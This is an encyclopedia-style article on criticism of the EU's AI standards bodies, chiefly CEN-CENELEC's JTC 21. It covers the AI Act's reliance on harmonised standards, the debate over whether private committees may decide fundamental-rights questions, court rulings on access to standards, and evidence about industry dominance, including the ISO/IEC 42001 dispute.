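# Criticism of AI standards bodies as too slow or captured by industry

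## How AI standards are made and what legal force they have

AI standards bodies are committees that write technical standards for building, testing or managing AI systems, which anyone may choose to follow. Their work is especially important in the European Union because the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, relies on private standards bodies to fill in its details. The Act places demanding duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but states those duties in general terms. Critics say that the standards bodies deliver too late and that large firms and consultancies dominate them to the point of capture, in which the firms that rules should bind control the rule-making for their own benefit. Many also doubt that private committees have the legitimacy to settle questions of fundamental rights. Defenders reply that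 agreement among many parties takes time, that industry holds much of the necessary expertise, and that public authorities check the result before it has legal effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the standards were not ready.

### What the law leaves to standards

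This arrangement long predates the AI Act. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, according to the European Commission's reply to a 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. For example, a toy law can require that small parts not choke a child, while the standard gives the dimensions of the cylinder used to test them.

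*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* governs European standardisation. It defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to support EU law. The Commission asked two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards. Both are private, and their members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

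Engineers can measure a choking hazard in a toy, but the requirements in Article 9 of the AI Act are harder to assess. A provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the life of a high-risk system, and must reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and no method for setting one. Suppose a firm sells software for ranking job applicants and finds, after all its corrections, that the software still passes over qualified women slightly more often than qualified men. Statisticians can help the firm measure the gap, but whether it is acceptable is also a legal and moral question.

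The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the current version of its order for the standards, does not set an acceptable level of risk. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole lifecycle. Article 15 of the AI Act also leaves open what counts as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and there the Commission asked mainly for standards under which providers select, declare and validate their own accuracy metrics. On such points, the people drafting a standard can set a threshold, in which case a private committee decides what is acceptable, or they can set a procedure by which each provider decides for itself.

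### Articles 40 and 41

Article 40 of the Act gives harmonised standards legal force through a "presumption of conformity". If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, and the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A provider that follows only a standard on logging therefore gets no presumption on human oversight. Authorities can rebut the presumption, but the European Commission says the burden of proof shifts to them to disprove conformity. A standard has no such effect until its reference is published in the Official Journal, even if many firms already use it.

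A provider may ignore the standards, but it must then show through its own tests, documents and reasoning that the system meets each requirement, and it risks an authority interpreting "acceptable" differently. This route is easier for a large company with a legal department than for a start-up. So although the standards are legally voluntary, many providers will treat them as the rule. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that cited harmonised standards form part of EU law.

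Article 41 is the fallback. It allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, technical rules of its own, but only under conditions that *Article 41*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out closely. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no European standards organisation accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
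- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

Another condition for adopting common specifications is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements and none is likely within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum while drafting, and a committee of member state representatives must back the text before the Commission can adopt it. Once adopted, common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements in the Official Journal, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

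A provider that departs from common specifications must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent, a duty that Article 40 does not attach to harmonised standards. Common specifications are therefore somewhat closer to binding law. The third ground in the list also allows the Commission to act against drafts that are weak on fundamental rights.

### The committee and its members

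CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. According to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation that the Council of the EU circulated, organisations from more than 20 countries take part. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), each country sends a single delegation to a joint committee, and only national members vote, with one vote each. The chair and the secretary have no vote.

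Lower-level working groups draft the standards. National bodies appoint the experts in these groups, but the experts serve "in a personal capacity" and not as delegates of a country or, formally, of an employer. They should still know their national position, since a draft that ignores it may fail later.

A national mirror committee, the group within each national standards body that follows the European work, decides the country's vote. Interested parties such as companies, ministries, universities and associations can join the committee, but they do not vote on European standards themselves. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for members, calls it essential that the national vote reflect the balance of opinion among the country's interested parties. If they cannot agree, the national body should abstain.

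Regulation 1025/2012 tries to offset the advantage of those who can pay for experts. Article 5 obliges the European organisations to "encourage and facilitate" participation by small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups, in particular through four bodies that receive EU money. People call them the Annex III organisations, after an annex to that regulation (the AI Act has an Annex III of its own, which lists high-risk uses). They may join technical discussions, appoint experts to working groups and comment on drafts, without a vote. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman average annual grants for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

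| Organisation | Interest | Annual EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mainly monitors |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

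The SBS post matters because the convenor runs the meetings where three of the central standards are developed, but it does not give SBS a vote on the finished text.

Commission officials also attend. Seven had registered as "European Counsellors" by the time of the reply to the Ombudsman. They explain the Act, comment on drafts and warn of problems, but they do not write the standards or vote.

### The request of May 2023

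The European Commission began requesting standards before the AI Act became law. It issued a first draft request on 20 May 2022, hoping to have the standards ready when the Act began to apply, which it then expected around the turn of 2025. CEN and CENELEC formed a preparatory group to discuss content and timing, and ETUC commented as a member (CEN-CENELEC, *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*). The Commission issued a further version, *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), in December, with comments due by 3 January 2023. It adopted the request on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025.

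It covers ten areas:

1. risk management;
2. governance and quality of datasets;
3. record-keeping through logs;
4. transparency and information for users;
5. human oversight;
6. accuracy;
7. robustness;
8. cybersecurity;
9. quality management by providers, including monitoring after a system reaches the market;
10. conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules, whether the provider or an outside body carries it out.

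The decision of June 2025 replaced the 2023 request to match the final text of the Act, and kept the ten areas. The Commission had also written in the 2023 request that the public interest should have a prominent role. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) welcomed that sentence but found it unclear how the Commission would check compliance.

### From request to Official Journal

A harmonised standard on, say, risk management passes through six stages.

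| Stage | Who decides | Who may only comment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission, with a committee of member states; CEN and CENELEC accept or refuse | Annex III organisations, sector experts | A year for AI, from first draft to adoption; then one month to accept |
| Drafting | Working group experts, then national delegations in JTC 21 | Commission officials, observers | No fixed limit |
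| Public enquiry | National bodies, by vote | Anyone, through a national body | 12 weeks, or 16 with an extension |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Nobody, in effect: technical comments wait for the next revision | 8 weeks |
| Assessment | Commission, together with CEN and CENELEC | Member states and the European Parliament, by formal objection | No fixed limit |
| Citation | Commission | Member states and the European Parliament, by formal objection | "Without delay" once the standard satisfies the law |

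In 2022 the European Parliament and Council passed a law under which only representatives of national standards bodies can decide to accept a request for a standard, open the work items it needs and adopt the resulting standard.

A draft leaves the working group only when the convenor finds consensus there, and goes out to enquiry only when the committee chair finds consensus in the committee. CEN defines consensus as general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that has tried to reconcile the conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a consumer group that objects to the end has no veto, and much depends on whether the chair counts it as an important part of the interests concerned. A bloc that is clearly important can delay a text for a long time by refusing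 to drop a point. If every effort to reach consensus fails, the national delegations may decide by majority, and the chair must record any sustained opposition, including that of partner organisations, which are European associations without a vote.

During the enquiry, the national bodies collect comments from the public and cast a vote. JTC 21 must then decide what to do about each comment, which can take longer than the enquiry. If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical change, it may skip the formal vote. If the enquiry fails to produce consensus, the committee may hold a second one. If that also fails, the committee cannot hold a third and must either drop the project or consider publishing a lesser kind of document. A draft that goes through one enquiry and one formal vote spends at least 20 weeks in the two ballots, not counting the time for drafting and answering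 comments.

The majority a standard needs depends on whether CEN or CENELEC leads the project. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, a CEN project needs 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all those voting. A CENELEC project needs a simple majority of members and 71% of weighted votes. For standards the Commission has requested, the votes of one class of members, the "Blue-type" members, are also counted separately. If the two counts conflict, the Blue-type count ultimately prevails under CEN's *Voting policy*. Once a standard passes, members bound by the result must adopt it as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

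The Commission then compares the text with its request and with the Act. Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the law. For AI, the Commission has chosen to use staff from its AI Office and Joint Research Centre, though it can also call on outside consultants. Under their checklist, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A clause on "acceptable" risk will have difficulty meeting the first criterion unless the drafters have defined the word precisely. The Commission may refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with restrictions, but it does not consider itself entitled to interfere in the technical content during drafting. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection before or after citation, and the Commission rules on it.

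### The international route

JTC 21 can adopt international standards as well as write its own. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have a joint technical committee with a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces JTC 21's official scope, which includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption in Europe. Under the general rules, European committees must first check whether an acceptable international standard exists or whether the work could be done at international level. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC allow international committees to develop a text while the European organisations approve it in parallel. Adoption saves drafting time and lets firms work to one text worldwide.

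ISO and IEC standards were not written with the AI Act in mind, so the European Commission set a condition that harmonised standards for the Act should build on them only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and requirements, and with EU values. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how organisations can set up a management system for AI, and it seemed a candidate for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. The Commission judged it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed fundamentally from those of the Act, and asked for a new European standard.

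## The legitimacy debate: may private bodies write rules about fundamental rights?

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not mention CEN or CENELEC, but the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called them arguably the most important actors in it. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, they reasoned that most providers would follow the standards because doing so was cheaper and legally safer, so standardisation is "arguably where the real rule-making" will happen. Under the draft, providers of remote biometric identification systems could also assess themselves once harmonised standards for those systems existed. Until then, they needed an independent body's approval. The final Act still allows providers of certain high-risk systems to avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards.

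*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with a small number of experts, most of them from JTC 21, which is drafting the standards. Galvagna concluded that the Act probably contained a "regulatory gap", because lawmakers expected standards to explain what its duties on fundamental rights required, while the experts avoided the subject. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, wrote that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Regulation 1025/2012 mentions health, safety and the environment as matters for technical specifications, but not fundamental rights.

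These critics raise three separate objections: private bodies lack a democratic mandate, the people affected cannot take part on equal terms, and decisions about rights require case-by-case judgment, which no fixed procedure can supply.

### The democratic mandate and the Meroni doctrine

Voters can remove members of the European Parliament, but not the experts in a working group. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius connect this to the Meroni doctrine, a limit in EU law named after a steel company whose case the Court of Justice decided in 1958. Under the doctrine, a European institution may give an outside body clearly defined executive tasks if it can strictly review the work against objective criteria. It may not give the outside body wide discretion, because that body would then be making policy in the institution's place.

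Setting the dimensions of a test cylinder for toys looks like an executive task, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that even safety standards contain value judgments about acceptable risk. Deciding how much unequal treatment of job applicants is "acceptable" looks much more like policy. According to Galvagna, the EU institutions hold that legislators must define essential requirements precisely enough to leave only technical decisions to standards bodies, and they give the maximum permitted exposure to a hazard as an example of a choice for legislators. An EU law on watercraft, for instance, sets maximum noise levels in decibels. A standards committee that set an equivalent limit for discrimination would be making the kind of choice that the institutions say belongs to legislators.

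The EU's Court of Justice considered a related question in *James Elliott Construction*. The construction firm had laid the floors of a Dublin youth centre on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, the floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, and on appeal Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

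The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity. The judges accepted that manufacturers could prove compliance by other means, but held that this did not remove the standard's legal effects. They also noted that member states could not impose extra requirements on construction products that met the standard. A text written by a private body can therefore limit what an elected national parliament may require.

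The James Elliott judgment describes harmonised standards as "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission" to explain why the court had jurisdiction to interpret the standard. This description does not settle the Meroni objection, though it sounds like an answer to it, because the judges did not decide whether a court could declare a standard invalid or whether the system as a whole delegates power lawfully. *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) reports that the European Parliament responded in July 2017 by calling for more control and accountability.

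Defenders of the system point out that before 1985, the EU tried to write technical detail into its directives. Dingemann and Kottmann (2020), in *Legal Opinion On the European System of Harmonised Standards*, quote the legal scholar Harm Schepel, who wrote that these directives took so long that they were "often outdated long before they entered into force". AI changes faster than most products of that period. ITIF, an American think tank, makes a related argument about expertise in *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023). It calls standards for measuring accuracy and robustness difficult and slow to develop, and mocks the idea that the EU could write them better and faster without the international experts. This is a good argument for letting engineers design the tests, but it does not explain why they should decide how much discrimination a society accepts.

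Dingemann and Kottmann, two lawyers commissioned by the German economics ministry, also offer a legal defence. They read *James Elliott* narrowly, as a ruling on which questions national courts may refer to the Court of Justice, and not as subjecting standards to the same conditions of validity as other EU law. They add that standards remain voluntary and that public authorities control how the process begins and ends. Member states can block a standardisation request in committee, and can sue the Commission if it wrongly cites a standard or wrongly refuses to. Both lawyers later represented CEN before the Court of Justice.

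However, the same opinion holds that the Commission's review before citation should be mainly formal, checking whether the standard is complete and consistent and whether it matches the request and the law. The Commission must not replace the agreed content with its own rules, and the regulation does not provide for a full check of whether the drafting was inclusive. If that is right, the review gives little protection against a poor value judgment in a complete and consistent text. Gornet and Maxwell add that the Commission lacks the staff and technical capacity to examine standards comprehensively, and that the Parliament and the member states can lodge formal objections but have no veto.

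In 2023 Advocate General Medina, whose opinions advise the Court of Justice without binding it, proposed instead that the Commission be treated as adopting harmonised standards and the standards bodies as only preparing them. The standards would then have a politically accountable author, and the Meroni objection would be much weaker, provided that the Commission really examined the value judgments in each text. The AI Act gives the Commission firmer grounds to do so than earlier product laws did, since Article 41 expressly addresses the case where standards neglect fundamental rights, a provision that did not exist when Dingemann and Kottmann wrote.

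### Taking part on equal terms

Gornet and Maxwell describe standards as products of political steering by both public and private powers. If a standard is a compromise between rival interests, its fairness depends partly on who helped negotiate it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted in 2021 that the communities most affected by AI could participate meaningfully, because the vast majority have no experience of standardisation and some have no organisation at EU level.

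Galvagna found that the entry rules alone exclude most civil society groups. To become a partner organisation of JTC 21, an association needs member organisations in at least four CEN-CENELEC countries, and fewer than a quarter of the groups surveyed met this condition. To qualify for EU money as an Annex III organisation, a group needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states, which none of the groups at Galvagna's workshop had. Asylum seekers, for example, have no funded body of their own, although the AI Act covers systems that border authorities use on them.

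Groups that do get in need a lot of time. Philippe Saint-Aubin, an expert for the European Trade Union Confederation, estimated the work at two to ten hours a month for each standard, and a standard takes two to five years. Experts who miss meetings lose influence. After commenting on one 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found the confederation's suggestions in a single footnote. This is limited evidence of exclusion, because David Filip, who convenes an international working group on trustworthy AI, told Galvagna that even industry experts are "lucky" to see one to three of their lines in a final text. Lack of money is only part of the problem. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC asked a coalition of fifteen groups working on AI policy how to reword the Act's vaguest requirements, and received no feedback.

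Giovannini's account of a standard for lifts supports both sides of the debate. The drafters came mainly from Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers, and they chose a colour contrast for the button panels that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission then refused to cite the standard. Unequal participation produced a bad rule, and public review stopped it. But it is much harder for a reviewer to show that a clause on "acceptable" bias is wrong than to measure colour contrast.

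Galvagna proposed funding more kinds of organisations and more individual experts, along with a central hub to help them follow the work. Galvagna conceded that this would probably not supply the legal and political guidance missing from the Act, and suggested either common specifications from the Commission or a public benchmarking institute to take up the questions JTC 21 avoids.

### Access to the finished standards

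People who had no part in drafting a standard may also have to pay to read it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put the usual price at a few hundred euros. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, and it refused to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Gornet and Maxwell explain that the judges reasoned that individuals may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

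The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, and it left unclear whether the Commission must publish all of them or only release them on request. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", while CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment did not call their copyright into question. The ruling has a limited effect on the legitimacy debate because it helps people read a standard after adoption but gives them no say in the important choices made before then.

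The dispute then moved to international standards, which matter for AI because JTC 21 can adopt texts from SC 42. On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release ISO and IEC standards to people who had requested them, and on 6 December both organisations sued to annul that decision. According to the General Court's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the March judgment covered only European harmonised standards, that the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation, and that it would release the texts to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law does not apply.

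In a separate case about cigarettes, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on access to ISO standards in April 2026. An EU directive limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted a different method, and a Rotterdam court had agreed that the ISO method did not take enough account of smokers covering part of the filter. According to the Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), access to such standards must be free and the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation had been able to read the standards, so it could not insist on another method. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and said it left copyright protection untouched.

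In that case the legislature had made the ISO methods compulsory, so the ruling does not apply directly to voluntary harmonised standards. It does show that free access to a standard achieves little for someone who thinks the standard measures the wrong thing.

### How a system can pass a bias standard and still discriminate

A toy that passes a choking test is safe in that respect in every home. Whether software discriminates depends on who uses it, on whom, and for what purpose. Take again the firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, and suppose that a harmonised standard on bias prescribed four steps:

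1. Collect test data on qualified applicants from four groups of the population.
2. Measure what share of the qualified applicants in each group the software rejects.
3. Calculate the average of the four rates.
4. If the average is 12% or less, record the result and sell the software. Otherwise, correct the software and test again.

Two invented systems might produce these rejection rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average |
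|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| System 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 34% | 10% |

Both systems pass, but System 2 rejects about a third of the qualified applicants in group D, 17 times the rate for any other group, even though its provider has followed every step. Gornet and Maxwell describe this weakness in average-based fairness measures for facial recognition, where the average can hide very poor performance on one group.

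The drafters could instead compare the best-served group with the worst-served. That would flag System 2, which has a gap of 32 percentage points, but Gornet and Maxwell warn that such measures are unstable. If the test data include only ten qualified people from group D, one more rejection raises the rejection rate among them by ten points, and a firm may pass or fail by chance.

Even with better statistics, someone would have to decide what the software should aim for. James Davenport, a British representative in JTC 21, gave Galvagna the example of a program that draws up a shortlist of 20 job applicants. Suppose 150 men and 50 women apply, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Equal numbers would mean ten men and ten women. A list that mirrors the applicants would have fifteen men and five women, and one that mirrors the qualified applicants would have about thirteen men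 and seven women. Davenport pointed out that no UK or EU law specifies which pattern is right, though a programmer has to choose one. He thought it unreasonable for policymakers who had not given an answer themselves to expect one from standards bodies.

The legal answer can also change from one job to the next. EU equality law allows an employer to use a criterion that disadvantages women if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Software that marks down applicants for a long break from work will tend to hurt women, who more often take time off to care for children. A hospital might be able to justify that for surgeons, who need recent practice. It would be much harder to justify for office clerks, even if the software and the measured gap were identical, so a single threshold in a standard cannot separate the two cases.

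Many people in the standards committees agree. Ansgar Koene, another British representative, told Galvagna that JTC 21's experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define social norms. They preferred to write procedures and documentation rules that would help public authorities apply their own thresholds. Filip gave the example of a system that monitors workers to protect them from injury. A committee can work out how to reduce deaths from machinery, Filip said, but not how much privacy workers should give up for that protection.

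This restraint largely answers the charge that private committees are legislating on fundamental rights. But if neither the standard nor the authorities set a limit, the result is Galvagna's regulatory gap, in which the decision falls to a provider with a commercial interest in the outcome.

Gornet and Maxwell propose that standards define the available measures, a common vocabulary and good ways of managing risk, while regulators and judges decide which measure suits a case and what result is acceptable. The provider of System 2 would then have to disclose all four rejection rates, and an authority or court would ask whether anything justified the 34%. They doubt that harmonised standards will stay within these limits, because a text that confers a presumption of conformity must specify the point at which a system complies.

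Courts still make the final decisions on rights. The presumption concerns the requirements of the AI Act and does not replace equality law, so a rejected applicant from group D can still sue the employer. An authority can also try to rebut the presumption. Both would need evidence, most usefully the rejection rate for each group. If the standard requires the provider to record only the average, they may never get those rates.

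## Who sits on the committees: the charge of industry dominance, January 2025 to November 2026

The experts who draft a bias standard decide whether providers must record a rejection rate for every group or only an average. CEN and CENELEC do not publish these experts' names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, tried to find them out in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. It concluded that industry dominates JTC 21 and that large technology companies use that dominance to keep the standards weak.

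### What outsiders can learn about the experts

According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), members of JTC 21 can use an online platform to see each other's contact details and the national body that appointed each person, but not each other's employers. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that its own officials cannot see employers there either.

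Corporate Europe Observatory blamed strict secrecy rules and quoted a code of conduct that bars participants from revealing the identity or affiliation of others. The full clause, which the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, is narrower. It applies when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Experts may therefore name their own employers, and many do on LinkedIn. A separate rule bars sharing working documents outside the participating bodies. In practice, people read the rules broadly. An anonymous expert from a non-profit said the rules prevented any discussion of who sat on the committee.

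### The count of 143 people

The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom others described as members. It found a few more names in conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people identified, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society. The remaining 29 fell outside these categories. Corporations and consultancies together accounted for 55% of the total.

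Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that its list of 143 people was incomplete and that it could not confirm every name, but Euronews reported the 143 as the committee's membership. The European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the list omitted 57. Corporate and consultancy experts would then make up 39% of the committee if none of the missing 57 were in those categories, and 67.5% if all of them were. To be a majority, they would need at least 23 of the 57.

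The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of members advertise their role more than others, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act gains more from displaying a committee seat than a civil servant does. The 55% may therefore be too high. However, the European Commission accepted the main point, writing on 8 January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

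The evidence is firmer for the national mirror committees, because a few national bodies publish their lists. Corporate Europe Observatory counted three of them:

| Mirror committee | Members | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | One in five | 2 people |
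| Netherlands | 52 | 30 | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

Three countries cannot represent all of Europe, but industry majorities in their mirror committees matter more than a majority in a working group, since mirror committees decide the national votes. Even so, an industry majority does not control its country's vote, because a divided committee is supposed to abstain.

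The counts give less support to the more specific charge in the group's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US corporations. They made up 9% of the whole sample, the same share as civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two, Google had at least one and Huawei had four. Euronews gave Google at least three, which is right only if two people who had recently left are included. With so few seats, Big Tech could dominate JTC 21 only if its experts had far more influence than others.

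### How a few experts could have a large influence

A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory about experts from two countries who defended the same comment and worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and all had the same line manager.

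This could mislead a convenor who has to judge whether a working group has reached consensus. Participants in a meeting hear only each speaker's name and country, so seven people from seven countries sound like broad agreement. A convenor who knew that all seven had the same employer could treat them as one interest.

Companies can also gain an advantage by supplying the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, a longtime participant in standard-setting, explained that a project often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it as the first text. The company then has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

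Some of the group's claims rest on public records or named witnesses, and others only on anonymous interviews:

| Claimed route of influence | Evidence from records or named people | What rests on anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| One firm in several delegations | Dornier and Shrishak describe it; Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM sit on both the French and British committees | The seven colleagues from seven countries |
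| Consultants with undisclosed clients | Consultants need not publicly declare whom they represent; Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several experts in JTC 21 | That large firms pay consultants to fill national committees |
| Heads of delegation | A Microsoft employee heads the Irish delegation | That heads sway others by the way they present a position |
| Few active drafters | None | That in one national committee about twenty people follow the work and at most five write |

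The group also reported that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations, but it named only the Irish one. The rules require a head of delegation to present the national committee's agreed position, so the post offers more influence over tone and timing than over the vote.

Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, together with the Irish standards body, and Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that the next plenary after Dublin's took place at a university in Bath. Hosting or sponsoring a meeting is weak evidence that a company controls the text of a standard, though it may earn the company goodwill.

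### The international committee

Corporate Europe Observatory found a larger corporate presence in SC 42, the international committee whose standards JTC 21 can adopt. In January 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened working groups, as did a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Editors draft the text of a standard between meetings. Of seven international standards with a listed editor, six had editors from corporations, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

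These facts concern the leading posts. The group had no count of SC 42's ordinary members, so it used a study from 2004, before SC 42 existed, that covered ISO as a whole. In that study, industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. The claim that SC 42 consists almost entirely of Big Tech comes from unnamed people who had worked in both committees.

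The barrier to civil society participation is easier to document. Dornier pointed out that the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join international work and would need twice the resources to follow both the European and international levels. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that none of its contributors could attend SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person, so they relied on the meeting's documents.

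SC 42's work can carry over to Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 had high or very high similarity to international ones. SC 42 also leads the drafting of a standard on logging, one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the Observatory that global players want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

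That preference has legal consequences, because only requirements help create a presumption of conformity. A recommendation that a provider "should" test for bias gives an authority nothing definite to check. An anonymous expert active in both committees said that lobbying had kept many international standards at the level of recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money".

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

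The best test of capture is a case where large firms wanted one result and the law required another. The dispute over whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the standard for Article 17's quality management system is close to such a case.

The same anonymous expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the European project. The push may have been practical rather than cynical, since a company that already follows 42001 saves money if Europe accepts it, and adopting a finished text is normally quicker than writing a new one.

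ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act for two reasons. First, Hallensleben said that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. A well-organised company can still sell a harmful system. Second, the European Commission, which rejected 42001 for Article 17, explained that "risk" in ISO's usage is risk to the organisation, while in the Act it is risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

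Suppose the firm that sells software for ranking job applicants expects lawsuits over the software's treatment of women to cost €200,000, and a correction to cost €500,000. If risk means risk to the firm, leaving the software alone looks sensible. Under the Act, the harm to the women counts in its own right, and the firm must reduce that harm to an acceptable level even if paying the claims would be cheaper. The anonymous expert warned that the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit in this way, and said that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 before it came up in JTC 21.

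JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line, following it where it matched the Act and departing from it elsewhere. According to ETUC, the working group unanimously agreed on a separate European draft on 14 October 2025. The draft was out for public enquiry until 22 January 2026.

If large technology firms had controlled JTC 21, 42001 would probably have become the European standard. They had experience, several delegations and the editor, but still lost on the main point. This counts strongly against full capture, but it does not prove that they had little influence. The unanimous vote means that their experts accepted the replacement too. The Commission also had a decisive advantage in this dispute because it could refuse to cite a text whose definition of risk openly contradicted the Act, whereas a weak test in a long standard would be harder for it to spot.

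Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, but it named no source for that figure. Some interviewees suspected that large firms caused such delays on purpose to keep the work at the international level. Nobody made that accusation on the record, and a sincere disagreement over 42001 would have caused the same delay.

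### JTC 21's own questionnaire

On 14 March 2025, two months after *Bias baked in*, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure appears to contradict both the LinkedIn count and the Commission's January 2025 statement.

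Both counts could be accurate, because they cover different groups: people who mention JTC 21 online and people who answered a questionnaire. Experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to answer the questionnaire, and the Commission gave no response rate. Membership may also have changed between the two counts.

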